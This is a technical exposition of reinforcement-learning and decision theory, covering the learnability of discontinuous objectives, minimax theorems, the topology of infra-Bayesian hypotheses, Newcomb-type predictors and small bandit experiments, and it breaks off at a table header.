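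Even a simple goal can lack an optimal policy. If pressing a button at step n lights a lamp with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise breaks it, no policy is optimal for the goal "the lamp lights some day". This environment needs infinitely many states because the probability depends on n, which is unbounded. If an environment has finitely many states and the next state depends only on the current state and action, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for reaching a goal, even though the goal is still discontinuous.

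### Learning from finitely many samples

Yang, Littman and Carbin study environments of this finite kind, with unknown transition probabilities. They call an objective *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if it can be learned from a number of samples fixed in advance. A temporal-logic objective is PAC-learnable exactly when it has a fixed horizon, and every continuous objective is PAC-learnable. They also prove that if an objective is computable, meaning that a program can compute it to any desired accuracy from the history, then it is uniformly continuous and an algorithm can learn it within a bounded number of computation steps as well as samples.

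Yang and colleagues prove that temporal-logic objectives need a fixed horizon. Their proof uses environments like the lever box in which each pull works only with a small probability p. Finding the right lever with error probability δ below one half takes at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, even if the algorithm can try any action in any state.

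They extend this to every temporal-logic formula without a fixed horizon by finding a history that ends by repeating some block forever, and another ending that reverses whether the formula holds, however many repetitions come before it. For "the lamp never lights", the block is "dark" and the other ending starts with "lit". Histories that switch to the other ending after more and more repetitions converge to the first history, so the objective is discontinuous there. The proof uses this discontinuity to construct an environment that repeats the block until a rare event decides the outcome.

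The positive results in Yang and colleagues' later paper use compactness. To find a sufficient horizon for a computable objective, their algorithm tries H = 1, 2, 3, … and runs the program on every sequence of H steps. It stops at the first H for which no run reads past step H. It then treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state and applies a known learning algorithm for finite horizons. For the lever box, 44 steps give 4^44 histories, or about 3 × 10^26. So continuity alone guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number can be too large to be practical.

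Their example of a learnable but discontinuous objective is 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab… and 1 for all others. They say that every policy is optimal for it, but an agent with memory might choose actions that produce the sequence. The objective is still learnable, because a policy that looks only at the current state produces this sequence with probability zero in any finite environment, and is therefore optimal without any samples.

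All this assumes that the learner can reset the environment. In the lever box, where the first pull fixes the lamp's state forever, a learner with resets needs only one trial. Without resets, no single policy has low regret for every possible correct lever. This is true even though discounted utility is continuous, because continuity limits how much the distant future matters but does not make early mistakes reversible.

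### Learning in the limit

An agent may still learn a discontinuous goal if no bound on its learning time is required. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for all temporal-logic objectives and for the larger class that finite automata can express. The method translates the objective into a long-run average reward and solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ tending to 1. The rewards need a finite memory of earlier moves. For example, the goal may be for a car to visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits once and then circles gets the same average reward as one that circles from the start without visiting.

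*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the objective of reaching a goal state. With probability 1, its algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2^(−k), and aims for a policy within 2^(−k) of optimal with failure probability at most 2^(−k). For large enough k, the assumption is true and 2^(−k) is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best values among the finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Any such policy within 2^(−k) of optimal is then optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

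For three states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the lower bound on this gap is about 4 × 10^(−18), which the tolerance reaches at stage 58. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, however, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable value began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent was acting well long before it had evidence of this. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because computing the decisive stage requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities.

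### Does continuity neglect the future?

Yang and colleagues treat continuity as a way to make an objective learnable. They argue that without PAC-learnability nothing can assure that a learned policy is nearly optimal, and they suggest that researchers design objectives to be continuous. One existing design is geometric linear temporal logic, in which each "eventually" or "always" expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "the lamp eventually lights" expires with probability 0.01 per step, a history in which the lamp first lights at step k has value 0.99^k, and the first 459 steps determine the value to within 0.01.

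Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, object that discounting puts short-term gains ahead of long-term performance, which is the wrong priority for never-ending tasks such as monitoring or industrial control. They also cite the practical argument that a policy's discounted value depends on its starting state, so when a neural network can represent only some policies, there may be no representable policy that is best from every state. Raising γ toward 1 reduces the conflict with long-run goals, but it makes many algorithms unstable, and the γ required depends on the unknown environment.

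The lever box illustrates the last point. Suppose L lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks it, while each pull of R lights it with probability p and otherwise does nothing. An agent that wants the lamp to light some day should pull R until the lamp lights. If a first light at step k is worth γ^k, this plan has value p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01 that is about 0.09, so the agent pulls L instead, which is worth 0.5. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the plan's value to 0.91, but with p = 0.0001 it is again about 0.09. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a general theorem that no translation of reachability goals into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even nearly optimal policies.

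Average reward also has drawbacks. Kazemi and colleagues require the environment to be *communicating*, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state, or to satisfy a slightly weaker condition. This largely excludes irreversible mistakes. They also restrict their logical goals to those that no finite beginning can violate. This rules out "never enter the bad state" but permits "from some time on, never enter the bad state", which allows any finite number of failures. Discounting neglects the far future, whereas the long-run average neglects every finite period, so a lamp that stays dark for a billion steps and is lit ever after has a long-run share of lit steps equal to 1.

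Continuity does have ethical content, because a continuous utility function that is impartial between all times must be constant. Suppose utility depends only on when the lamp is lit, and exchanging what happens at any two steps never changes it. Then all histories in which the lamp is lit exactly once have the same utility. As the lit step gets later, these histories converge to permanent darkness, so by continuity permanent darkness has that utility too. By the same argument, changing any history at finitely many steps doesn't affect its utility. But finitely many changes can make one history agree with another for as long as we like, so by continuity all histories have the same utility.

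A continuous utility function can still weight the first trillion steps equally, so much of Kazemi and colleagues' criticism applies to low values of γ rather than to continuity itself. Learnability gives only limited support for assuming continuity. Reachability is a discontinuous objective, yet it is PAC-learnable given a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and without that bound the agent can still learn in the limit. Only some guarantees require continuity, so a designer who assumes it for convenience is also deciding how much the far future should count.

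## Optimal policies and minimax theorems over sets of environments

With a continuous utility function U, an agent that knows its environment has a best policy, because expected utility varies continuously with the policy and the space of policies is compact. An agent that uses the maximin rule considers a set E of environments instead, and judges each policy π by its guarantee

v(π) = inf { μ^π(U) : μ in E }.

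### Why a maximin policy exists

Suppose A and O are finite. Let V be the supremum of v over all policies, and take policies π₁, π₂, … whose guarantees converge to V. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π. In each environment in E, the expected utility of πₖ converges along this subsequence to that of π. Since the expected utility of πₖ is at least v(πₖ), that of π is at least V. So v(π) = V, and π is a maximin policy. In topological terms, an infimum of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, and an upper semicontinuous function on a compact space attains its maximum.

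The set E does not have to be compact, closed or convex. Compactness matters only for whether a worst environment exists. Suppose E consists of the environments in which L lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and R lights it with a constant probability above 0.3. The policy "always R" has a guarantee of 0.3, but no environment in E attains it, so it has no worst environment. "Always L" is still a maximin policy. The same proof, with signs reversed, shows that some policy minimizes the worst-case regret over E. If the agent has a prior over countably many such sets, a best policy also exists, because the weighted sum of the guarantees is again upper semicontinuous.

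A maximin policy still exists if the utility function is only upper semicontinuous, because expected utility is then upper semicontinuous in the policy. For example, an agent that wants the lamp never to go dark has a maximin policy. But the agent with the button that gives a larger reward the longer the agent waits has no best policy, even in a single environment.

When O is finite, v is also continuous, because a small change of policy changes the agent's beliefs only slightly, whatever the environment. If a counter replaces the lamp, v can jump. In the earlier example, the counter may first show any number k, and policy k pulls R at step 1 only after seeing k. If pulling L at step 1 is worth 1 and pulling R is worth 0, each of these policies guarantees only 0, but their limit, "always L", guarantees 1. Such an upward jump at the limit cannot prevent v from attaining a maximum.

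### Hypotheses that depend on the whole policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one box or both. The second box contains a small sum, and a predictor puts a large sum in the first only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. An environment as defined so far cannot express this, because its response depends only on the history and the current action, not on what the agent would do in other situations. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets a hypothesis Θ assign to each policy π its own set Θ(π) of a-measures.

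To ensure that an optimal policy exists, the theory requires *Hausdorff continuity*. This means that the set of pairs (m, b) in Θ(π) for which the total mass of m plus b is below some bound must vary continuously with π in Hausdorff distance. The bound is chosen large enough to include all minimal points. It is needed because upper completion adds pairs of every mass c. If two policies first differ at step n, such a pair may have to move by cγ^n, which grows without bound as c increases.

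Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem in endless rounds, and the predictor fills the box in each round only if it expects the agent to take one box in the next 100 rounds. If the agent changes its policy at round 1,000,000, the contents of the box change only from round 999,900 onward, so the agent's beliefs change only slightly. Hausdorff continuity allows this predictor, but it excludes one that fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box in every round forever. With that predictor, an agent that takes one box for n rounds and both boxes afterwards finds the box empty from the start, however large n is. As n grows, these policies converge to "always take one box", but under that policy the box is full.

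An optimal policy can be shown to exist under a weaker condition than Hausdorff continuity. It is enough that whenever πₖ converges to π, every member of Θ(π) is a limit of members of the sets Θ(πₖ). Let M be a worst member of Θ(π), and let Mₖ in Θ(πₖ) converge to M. The guarantee of πₖ is at most the value of U under Mₖ, and these values converge to the guarantee of π. Guarantees therefore cannot drop in the limit, which is all that the existence proof uses. The condition is not necessary, since the predictor that looks at all rounds violates it and an optimal policy still exists. In that case the guarantee jumps upward at "always take one box", which is optimal.

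If a hypothesis has no optimal policy, its expected utility must jump down at some limit of policies. Suppose a predictor examines the agent's policy and then supplies one of two lever boxes. In the working box, L always lights the lamp and R never does. In the broken box, the lamp never lights. The predictor supplies the working box if the agent would ever pull R in it, and the broken box otherwise. With the discounted utility and γ = 0.9, an agent that pulls R once, at step n, gets 1 − 0.1 · 0.9^n, which is 0.9 for n = 0, about 0.965 for n = 10 and about 0.999997 for n = 100. As n grows, these policies converge to "always L", which gets 0. No policy gets 1, because an agent that never pulls R gets the broken box, and an agent that pulls R loses the light at that step. Randomizing doesn't help if the predictor supplies the working box whenever R has a positive probability. The utility function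 is continuous and the space of policies is compact, so the lack of an optimum is due to the hypothesis alone.

One can also represent a predictor by an ordinary set of environments, one for each policy the predictor might expect. Each environment gives infinite reward if the agent ever departs from the expected policy, so the worst case never involves a wrong prediction that the agent can expose. This encoding can fail in the limit. Suppose the agent sees whether the first box is full, and the predictor puts $100 in it only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave the $1 in the second box. Suppose also that the agent would leave the $1 in that situation, but the predictor expects it to take both. The first box is then empty, so the agent takes the $1 and never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. If the predictor fills the box by mistake with probability ε, the agent's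 expected reward in this environment is infinite for every ε > 0, but $1 at ε = 0. The limit therefore adds a bad case that is absent from all its approximations. Infra-Bayesianism can exclude this case with a finer topology, which records whether a departure remains possible even at probability zero.

### Matching pennies and Sion's theorem

Suppose again that an adversary disables one of the two levers and the other lights the lamp, but that the agent pulls only once. This is the game of matching pennies. The best guarantee of a deterministic policy is 0, because the adversary may have disabled the lever it pulls. If the adversary instead chooses a distribution first, a fair coin makes every policy light the lamp with probability ½, and no distribution holds the best policy below ½.

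The set of two deterministic policies is compact but not convex, so a lack of compactness does not explain this gap. If the agent can also toss a coin that the adversary does not see, it guarantees ½, and the gap closes.

Sion's theorem gives general conditions under which there is no gap. Let K be a compact convex subset of a topological vector space, which is a vector space whose topology makes addition and scaling continuous. Let Y be a convex subset of another such space, and let f be a real-valued function on K × Y such that

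- for each y, f(x, y) is upper semicontinuous and quasiconcave in x, and
- for each x, f(x, y) is lower semicontinuous and quasiconvex in y.

Then

max over x of inf over y of f(x, y) = inf over y of max over x of f(x, y).

A function is *quasiconcave* if, for every c, the points where it is at least c form a convex set, and *quasiconvex* if, for every c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. Linear functions are both. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, first proves the result for two compact sets and then shows that only one of them needs to be compact. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem*, states the result with the roles of the two sets swapped, so that the minimizing set is compact.

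The minimax equality can fail for quasiconcave-quasiconvex functions without semicontinuity. In Sion's counterexample, x and y range over [0,1], and the payoff is 0 if x < ½ and y = 0, or if x ≥ ½ and y = 1, and 1 otherwise. For every x some y makes the payoff 0, and for every y some x makes it 1, so sup_x inf_y of the payoff is 0 and inf_y sup_x is 1. The only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity in x at y = 1, where the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as x reaches ½.

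Expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the proof is short. The left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side, because choosing last is never a disadvantage. Suppose some number c lies strictly between them.

1. For every x in K, some y gives f(x, y) < c. For each y, the set of x with f(x, y) < c is open, by upper semicontinuity. These sets cover K, so by compactness finitely many points y₁, …, yₙ are enough.
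2. Send each x to the list of numbers f(x, y₁), …, f(x, yₙ). These lists form a convex set in n-dimensional space. None of them has all its entries at or above c.
3. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from the set of lists whose entries are all at least c. The hyperplane gives nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ with sum 1 such that the weighted average of the f(x, yᵢ) is at most c for every x.
4. The mixture y = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ then holds every x to at most c, so the right-hand side is at most c, which is a contradiction.

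This proof uses no topology on Y. Sion credits Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan with the corresponding theorem for a somewhat larger class of functions. Sion's own proof needs a combinatorial theorem about coverings of simplices, because separation by hyperplanes doesn't work for functions that are only quasiconcave and quasiconvex.

The minimax theorem requires at least one side's strategy set to be compact. Suppose the agent and the adversary each choose a natural number, and the agent gets 1 if its number is larger and 0 otherwise. Whatever distribution the agent uses, the adversary can choose a number so large that the agent almost never exceeds it, so the agent can't guarantee an expected payoff above 0. But if the adversary's distribution is fixed first, the agent can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes.

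### The worst prior

For an agent with infinite histories, let K be the set of probability distributions over deterministic policies. K is convex and, with finitely many actions and observations, compact in the weak topology. Let Y be the set of priors with finite support on the set of environments E. For a continuous utility function, the minimax theorem implies that the highest worst-case expected utility over E that a distribution in K can achieve equals the infimum, over priors in Y, of the highest expected utility achievable under that prior.

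An optimal policy for the worst prior is not necessarily a maximin policy. In matching pennies, the worst prior gives each lever an even chance of working. The policy "pull L" is optimal for that prior, with expected utility ½, but it guarantees only 0.

The mixture has to be over whole policies. Suppose an agent pulls lever L or R at each of two steps, and gets utility 1 if it pulls the same lever both times and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin once to choose between "always L" and "always R" gives expected utility 1, the average of the two policies' utilities. If the agent instead averages the two policies' action probabilities after each history, it makes a new toss at each step, and its expected utility is ½. Expected utility is therefore neither linear nor quasiconcave in the action probabilities, so Sion's theorem does not apply to them directly. However, Harold Kuhn proved that if an agent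 remembers its history, every mixture of deterministic policies is equivalent to some policy that randomizes after each history. The policy equivalent to the single toss chooses a lever at random at step 0 and then repeats that action.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use these ideas for partial monitoring, where a learner chooses among k actions for n rounds. An adversary fixes a sequence of outcomes in advance. Each outcome and action determine a loss between 0 and 1 and a signal, and the learner sees only the signal. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single action for the sequence. Their theorem states that the lowest worst-case regret of any policy equals the highest regret that a prior can force on a Bayesian who knows the prior. It assumes nothing about outcomes and signals, and requires only that k be finite. The proof has five steps:

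1. They give the outcomes and signals the discrete topology, in which every set is open, and consider only priors on finitely many outcome sequences. Every policy is then measurable, and every average over the prior is a finite sum.
2. A deterministic policy picks one of k actions after each finite sequence of signals. The space of these policies is a product of finite sets, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, even if there are uncountably many signals.
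3. The probability measures on this space form a convex set that is compact in the weak-* topology. (When the space is not metrizable, one has to restrict them to Radon measures, which compact sets approximate from within.)
4. For a fixed outcome sequence, a policy's regret depends only on the n actions it takes, so it is continuous in the product topology. Average regret is therefore continuous and linear in the mixture of policies. It is also linear in the prior, so Sion's theorem applies.
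5. Each mixture has the same regret on every outcome sequence as some policy that randomizes after each history.

The theorem turns bounds on Bayesian regret into bounds on worst-case regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári apply it to bandit problems, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. They analyze Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. With k actions and n rounds, its expected regret is at most √(2kn) for every prior. By the theorem, some policy therefore has regret at most √(2kn) against every sequence of losses, which halves the best previous bound. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 200. The argument doesn't identify the policy, and as matching pennies shows, solving the Bayesian problem for the worst prior may not produce it. They leave open whether the theorem extends to compact sets of actions.

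### Compact classes of credal hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy apply Sion's theorem on the environment's side. In their setting, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a, and the agent's current estimate M̄ has the same form. Suppose the agent draws its action from a distribution p. Let G(M) be the best guarantee under M minus the average guarantee under M̄ of the actions drawn from p. Let D(M) measure how far M̄ is from being a special case of M: it is the average, over actions, of the squared distance from the worst-placed member of M̄(a) to the nearest member of M(a). (The distance is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square is half the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of the two densities.)

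If G(M) is large and D(M) is small, the agent may be losing a lot without finding out. For each p, Appel and Kosoy consider nonnegative weights on hypotheses, with total at most 1, for which the weighted sum of D is at most ε². They take the largest weighted sum of G that such weights allow, and choose p to minimize it. The minimum is the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*. Their algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most 2T times the largest value of this coefficient over all estimates, plus terms that depend on the quality of the estimates.

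The constraint is awkward to work with, so they replace it with a price λ per unit of D (written γ in their paper):

1. For fixed p and fixed weights, subtract λ times the amount by which the weighted sum of D exceeds ε², and minimize over λ ≥ 0. If the weights satisfy the constraint, the minimum is the original sum of G, at λ = 0. If not, raising λ drives the expression to −∞.
2. If the class of hypotheses is compact, so is the set of weightings, in the weak topology. The expression is linear in the weights and in λ, so Sion's theorem lets them minimize over λ after maximizing over weights. The half-line λ ≥ 0 is not compact, but one compact side is enough.
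3. For fixed p and λ, a linear function of the weights has its maximum either at a single hypothesis with weight 1 or at the zero weighting.

The coefficient therefore equals the minimum over p and λ of

max(0, max over M of [G(M) − λD(M)]) + λε².

Suppose that for some p there is only one hypothesis, with G = 0.4 and D = 0.02, and that ε² = 0.01. The constraint allows weight at most ½, so the largest weighted sum is 0.2. Minimizing max(0, 0.4 − 0.02λ) + 0.01λ over the Lagrange multiplier λ also gives 0.2, at λ = 20.

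Compactness of the class is convenient but not necessary in this application. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so G is at most 1, and no value of λ above 1/ε² is useful. One can therefore restrict λ to the compact interval from 0 to 1/ε² and apply the Kneser–Fan theorem with the roles of the two sides exchanged. The equality then holds for any class of hypotheses, with suprema replacing maxima that may not exist.

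### When the environment can see the coin

A Bayesian never needs to randomize, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its components. *Why Be Random?* asks whether randomizing is only a heuristic or has a justification that this analysis misses, and lists game theory among the main sources of arguments for randomizing. In matching pennies, for example, a maximin agent can raise its guaranteed expected payoff from 0 to ½ by tossing a fair coin, provided the adversary chooses without seeing the result.

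If the adversary sees the agent's action before disabling a lever, it can respond to each action separately. The guarantee of a mixture is then the average of its actions' guarantees, so some single action guarantees at least as much. This version of matching pennies also has no gap, but both values are 0. The same holds if the adversary can predict the agent's random number generator, even if the draws look random to the agent.

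Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses also let the environment choose separately for each action. If the actions are the two levers, their framework cannot express that exactly one lever works. It can only allow both darkness and light after each lever, which guarantees nothing. The earlier encoding, in which the agent's action is the probability p of pulling R, avoids this problem because the hypothesis can then specify that the lamp lights with probability between p and 1 − p.

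The agent has to act on the toss even when it is secret. Suppose the coin selects L. If the agent considers only what can still happen, pulling L guarantees a probability of 0 of lighting the lamp, while tossing again guarantees ½, so an agent that reconsidered this way after every toss would toss forever. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by including what the agent would have received if the coin had selected R. Pulling L then completes a plan that guarantees ½, while tossing again completes a plan that lights the lamp with probability only ¼ if L is the working lever, so the agent pulls L.

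## Which topological assumptions carry claims about agents

If the agent has finitely many actions and observations and stops after n steps, it has finitely many possible histories. A belief is then a finite list of probabilities, and weak convergence, KR distance and total variation distance all have the same convergent sequences. The first test for each main result of infra-Bayesianism is whether the result has an elementary proof in this finite setting. The other two tests are whether dropping an assumption produces a counterexample, and whether another topology would change what the result implies about the agent.

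| Result | Finite setting | Without the assumption | With another topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality | holds for continuous functionals, by separating hyperplanes | the lim inf on a counter has no set of a-measures | the norm topology admits finitely additive beliefs |
| Updating | holds, by algebra | after a sharp event, sets with the same closure can update differently | total variation allows sharp events |
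| Mixing | holds, by weighted sums | an infinite mixture can have unbounded masses | no change |
| Optimal policies | exist, since there are finitely many deterministic policies | some predictors leave the agent without a best policy | the discrete topology makes every guarantee continuous but loses compactness |
| Learnability of countable classes | an inequality between regrets holds | the proof can fail if regret is unbounded | no change |
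| Policy-dependent hypotheses as sets of environments | can fail after one decision | a perfect predictor in transparent Newcomb | a finer topology restores the translation |

### Duality, updating and mixing

Duality needs continuity even if there is only one outcome. Suppose an agent gives utility 0 the value 0 and every positive utility the value 1. This valuation is concave, monotone and normalized. But any a-measure (m, b) that lies above it satisfies mf + b ≥ 1 for every f > 0, which implies b ≥ 1. Any set of such a-measures therefore gives utility 0 a value of at least 1. Continuity thus excludes an agent that values the slightest improvement on the lowest utility as highly as the highest utility.

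With infinitely many outcomes, the choice of topology used to define continuity also matters. Requiring continuity in the strict topology rather than the norm topology excludes the lim inf on a counter, and so also excludes an agent that, for each number n, is certain that the counter exceeds n.

Dynamic consistency follows from an algebraic identity and uses no topology. The likelihood must be continuous only because sets of distributions are closed in the weak topology. If they were closed in total variation instead, the agent could update on "the reading is above 0.5", because when distributions that give this event probability 1 converge in total variation, their limit also gives it probability 1. However, the space of beliefs would no longer be compact.

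For infinite mixtures, the original theory assumed that Σ ζᵢλᵢ is finite, where ζᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis i and λᵢ bounds the masses of its minimal points. Let hypothesis i have the functional min{1, 4^i·μ(f)} and weight 2^(−i), for i ≥ 1. The sum then diverges, and the mixture's slope at f = 0 is infinite. But for utilities between 0 and 1, the mixture is still concave, monotone, normalized and uniformly continuous, so it is an infradistribution. In this case the assumption only makes proofs easier. The assumption matters more if utilities can be negative and masses can exceed 1. With the functionals min{μ(f), 4^i·μ(f)} and the same weights, the mixture gives the constant utility −1 a value of −∞.

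### Two halves of continuity

The original theory used Hausdorff continuity to prove that an optimal policy exists with an infinite horizon. Diffractor later replaced it with the weaker condition that, for every continuous utility function, the guarantee is a lower semicontinuous function of the policy. Under this condition, the guarantee can drop at a limit of policies but cannot jump up. The existence proof instead needs upper semicontinuity, which rules out drops.

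In the working box, only L lights the lamp, and in the broken box, nothing does. Under one hypothesis, the agent gets the working box if it would ever pull R there, and may get either box otherwise. This hypothesis meets the weaker condition, but no policy is optimal, for the same reason as before. The agent's guarantee rises toward 1 as it delays its single pull of R, but is 0 if it never pulls R. The agent can still come within 0.001 of the supremum by pulling R only at step 44. If that is close enough, the existence of an exact optimum is convenient but not necessary.

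### Learning countably many hypotheses

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each of countably many hypotheses has positive prior weight ζᵢ. If some family of policies π_γ learns all of them, so that its regret on each tends to zero as γ tends to 1, then any family of policies that is optimal for the prior learns them too. The proof is short:

1. For any ε > 0, finitely many hypotheses have all but ε/2 of the prior weight. Regret is at most 1, so the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε/2 to the expected regret of π_γ.
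2. For γ close enough to 1, π_γ has regret below ε/2 on each of the finitely many hypotheses. Its expected regret under the prior is therefore below ε.
3. A policy that is optimal for the prior minimizes expected regret, so its expected regret is also below ε.
4. Regret is never negative, so the optimal policy's regret on hypothesis i is at most ε/ζᵢ. This tends to zero because ζᵢ is fixed.

Gelb's *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* instead proves the contrapositive: a family of policies that fails to learn the class is not optimal for the prior. The proof exchanges a limit with an infinite sum, which requires the regrets to have limits. The direct inequality does not require this. It also shows how slowly the agent may learn improbable hypotheses. If the agent's expected regret is 0.001, its regret on a hypothesis with weight 0.01 can be as large as 0.1.

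Compactness ensures only that a policy optimal for the prior exists. If no such policy exists, policies within 1 − γ of optimal learn the class just as well. Bounded regret is more important. Suppose that hypothesis i has weight 2^(−i), and that π_γ has regret 2^i on a single hypothesis i, where i grows without limit as γ tends to 1. The regret of π_γ on each fixed hypothesis tends to zero, but its expected regret stays at 1 or more, so the second step fails. Countability also matters, because a prior cannot give positive weight to each of uncountably many hypotheses.

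An agent can average over hypotheses while assuming the worst within each one. One way to justify this is to start with a simplicity prior over descriptions of the world that are too detailed to compute with, then replace each description with a coarser set that contains it. The result is a prior over tractable hypotheses, several of which may be true at once.

### A perfect predictor in transparent Newcomb

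In transparent Newcomb, the predictor puts $100 in the first box only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1 in the second box after seeing the first one full. The set of environments again contains one for each policy the predictor might expect. An agent that departs from the expected policy goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward, so the adversary avoids any prediction that the agent has a chance of contradicting.

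Suppose the predictor makes the wrong choice about filling the box 1% of the time, and the agent leaves the $1 if the box is full and takes it if the box is empty. When the predictor expects this policy, the agent's expected reward is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01. If the predictor wrongly expected the agent always to take the $1, the agent would have a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana, so the adversary avoids that environment. With a perfect predictor, the agent would get an empty box and $1 under the same wrong prediction.

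| If full | If empty | Guarantee, 1% error | Guarantee, no error, usual topology | Guarantee, no error, finer topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave the $1 | leave the $1 | $99.00 | $0 | $100 |
| leave the $1 | take the $1 | $99.01 | $1 | $100 |
| take the $1 | leave the $1 | $1.01 | $0 | $0 |
| take the $1 | take the $1 | $2.00 | $1 | $1 |

With the usual topology, always taking the $1 is among the best policies, even though leaving the $1 when the box is full would earn $100 from a perfect predictor. Taking the closure of the hypothesis adds a bad outcome here, because the expected reward drops from infinity to $1 when the error rate reaches zero. Taking the closure is harmless when expected utility is continuous.

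The order of operations also matters. Suppose the agent knows only that the error rate is positive and at most 1%. For each policy, one can first list the beliefs that leave no chance of Nirvana, then take the closure of each list. For "leave if full, take if empty", the closure adds only the belief that the box is full and the agent gets $100. But no ordinary set of environments produces these lists. An agent that always takes the $1 can experience "the box is empty and I take the $1". An agent that leaves the $1 only when the box is full would act the same way in that history, so any environment that produces it for the first agent also produces it for the second.

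Diffractor's solution uses *surmeasures*. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". If one with probability zero is also labelled "possible", the theory treats its probability as infinitesimal and its contribution to expected reward as infinite, so the adversary still avoids it.

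The corresponding topology adds an open set for each history h that ends in Nirvana, consisting of the measures that give h probability zero. Measures that give h positive probability therefore can't converge to one that gives it probability zero. The distance between two measures can be defined as the larger of the usual distance and γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under exactly one of them. As the error rate tends to zero, the beliefs in the example form a Cauchy sequence with no limit among ordinary measures. Diffractor proves that completing the space adds exactly the missing surmeasures.

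The finer topology is necessary only when a wrong prediction can keep the agent out of the situation where it would expose the error. Suppose a blackmailer writes only to people he expects to pay. If he wrongly expects an agent to pay, the agent receives the letter and can prove him wrong by refusing. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, the agent has to accept a slightly worse result in a good situation to make that situation possible, and a wrong prediction can keep the agent out of it.

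One can also avoid surmeasures by assigning beliefs directly to policies. Diffractor proves that translating such a hypothesis into one with surmeasures and back recovers the original. One can instead change the problem slightly, so that the agent occasionally acts against its intention and the predictor anticipates this. Every wrong prediction then has some chance of being exposed. The finer topology is therefore needed only to describe the unchanged problem with a set of environments, and an agent can make the right choice without that description.

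If Nirvana has a finite value of 1, the guarantee no longer jumps at the limit, but the problem appears before the limit. Suppose ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and x. The adversary has no reason to mispredict if the probability of exposing the error is at least x times the total variation distance to the nearest belief under a correct prediction. With a 1% error rate, the agent in the example exposes the prediction "always take the $1" with probability 0.01, and the distance is 0.99. The condition then requires x ≤ 0.0101, so $100 can be worth at most about a hundredth as much as Nirvana. If the predictor is perfect, no positive x works.

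### The developers' later verdict

Diffractor later found this first account of policy-dependent hypotheses embarrassing, and blamed its many technical conditions on publishing it as soon as possible instead of waiting for a more elegant version. The account combined infinite reward with utilities restricted to between 0 and 1, so it had to treat Nirvana as a special kind of event. In the later version, Nirvana comes from updating on the agent's own policy or action. A history that contradicts that policy or action gets the maximum utility, which is 1 or infinity depending on the range of utilities.

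The revision reduced nine general conditions on hypotheses to five and corrected the normalization condition, whose original form Diffractor could no longer explain. These changes and the withdrawal of the KR definition show that much of the early topology came from one way of presenting the theory. The revision kept the updating rule, dynamic consistency and most of the treatment of predictors, but the switch to lower semicontinuity removed the general guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

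### Beliefs as finite lists

Aryal and colleagues avoid most of the topology by storing a belief as a finite list of a-measures. Their program keeps only the extreme minimal points, since no others can determine a worst case. The update is linear before normalization, so it creates no new extreme minimal points. For independent levers, the program also replaces each history with the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each lever.

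The program combines beliefs in two ways. A Bayesian mixture takes one a-measure from each component and averages them with prior weights, while a "Knightian mixture" joins the lists without weights. The Bayesian mixture can take a lot of computation, because mixing ten hypotheses with two a-measures each can produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. A credal set with a curved boundary has infinitely many extreme points, so no finite list represents it exactly. Compactness ensures that some finite list comes within any given KR distance of it, but that list may be long.

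With a single a-measure, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret curves exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent on four two-lever problems. In a second test, one lever gave a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, with new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second lever, which gives a reward with probability at least 0.4. It had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were certain the probabilities lay at one corner of the permitted region, but, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever.

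A third test included a trap. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever could also make the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior over whether the world was risky, but it had an ordinary prior over which lever was which. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

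| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
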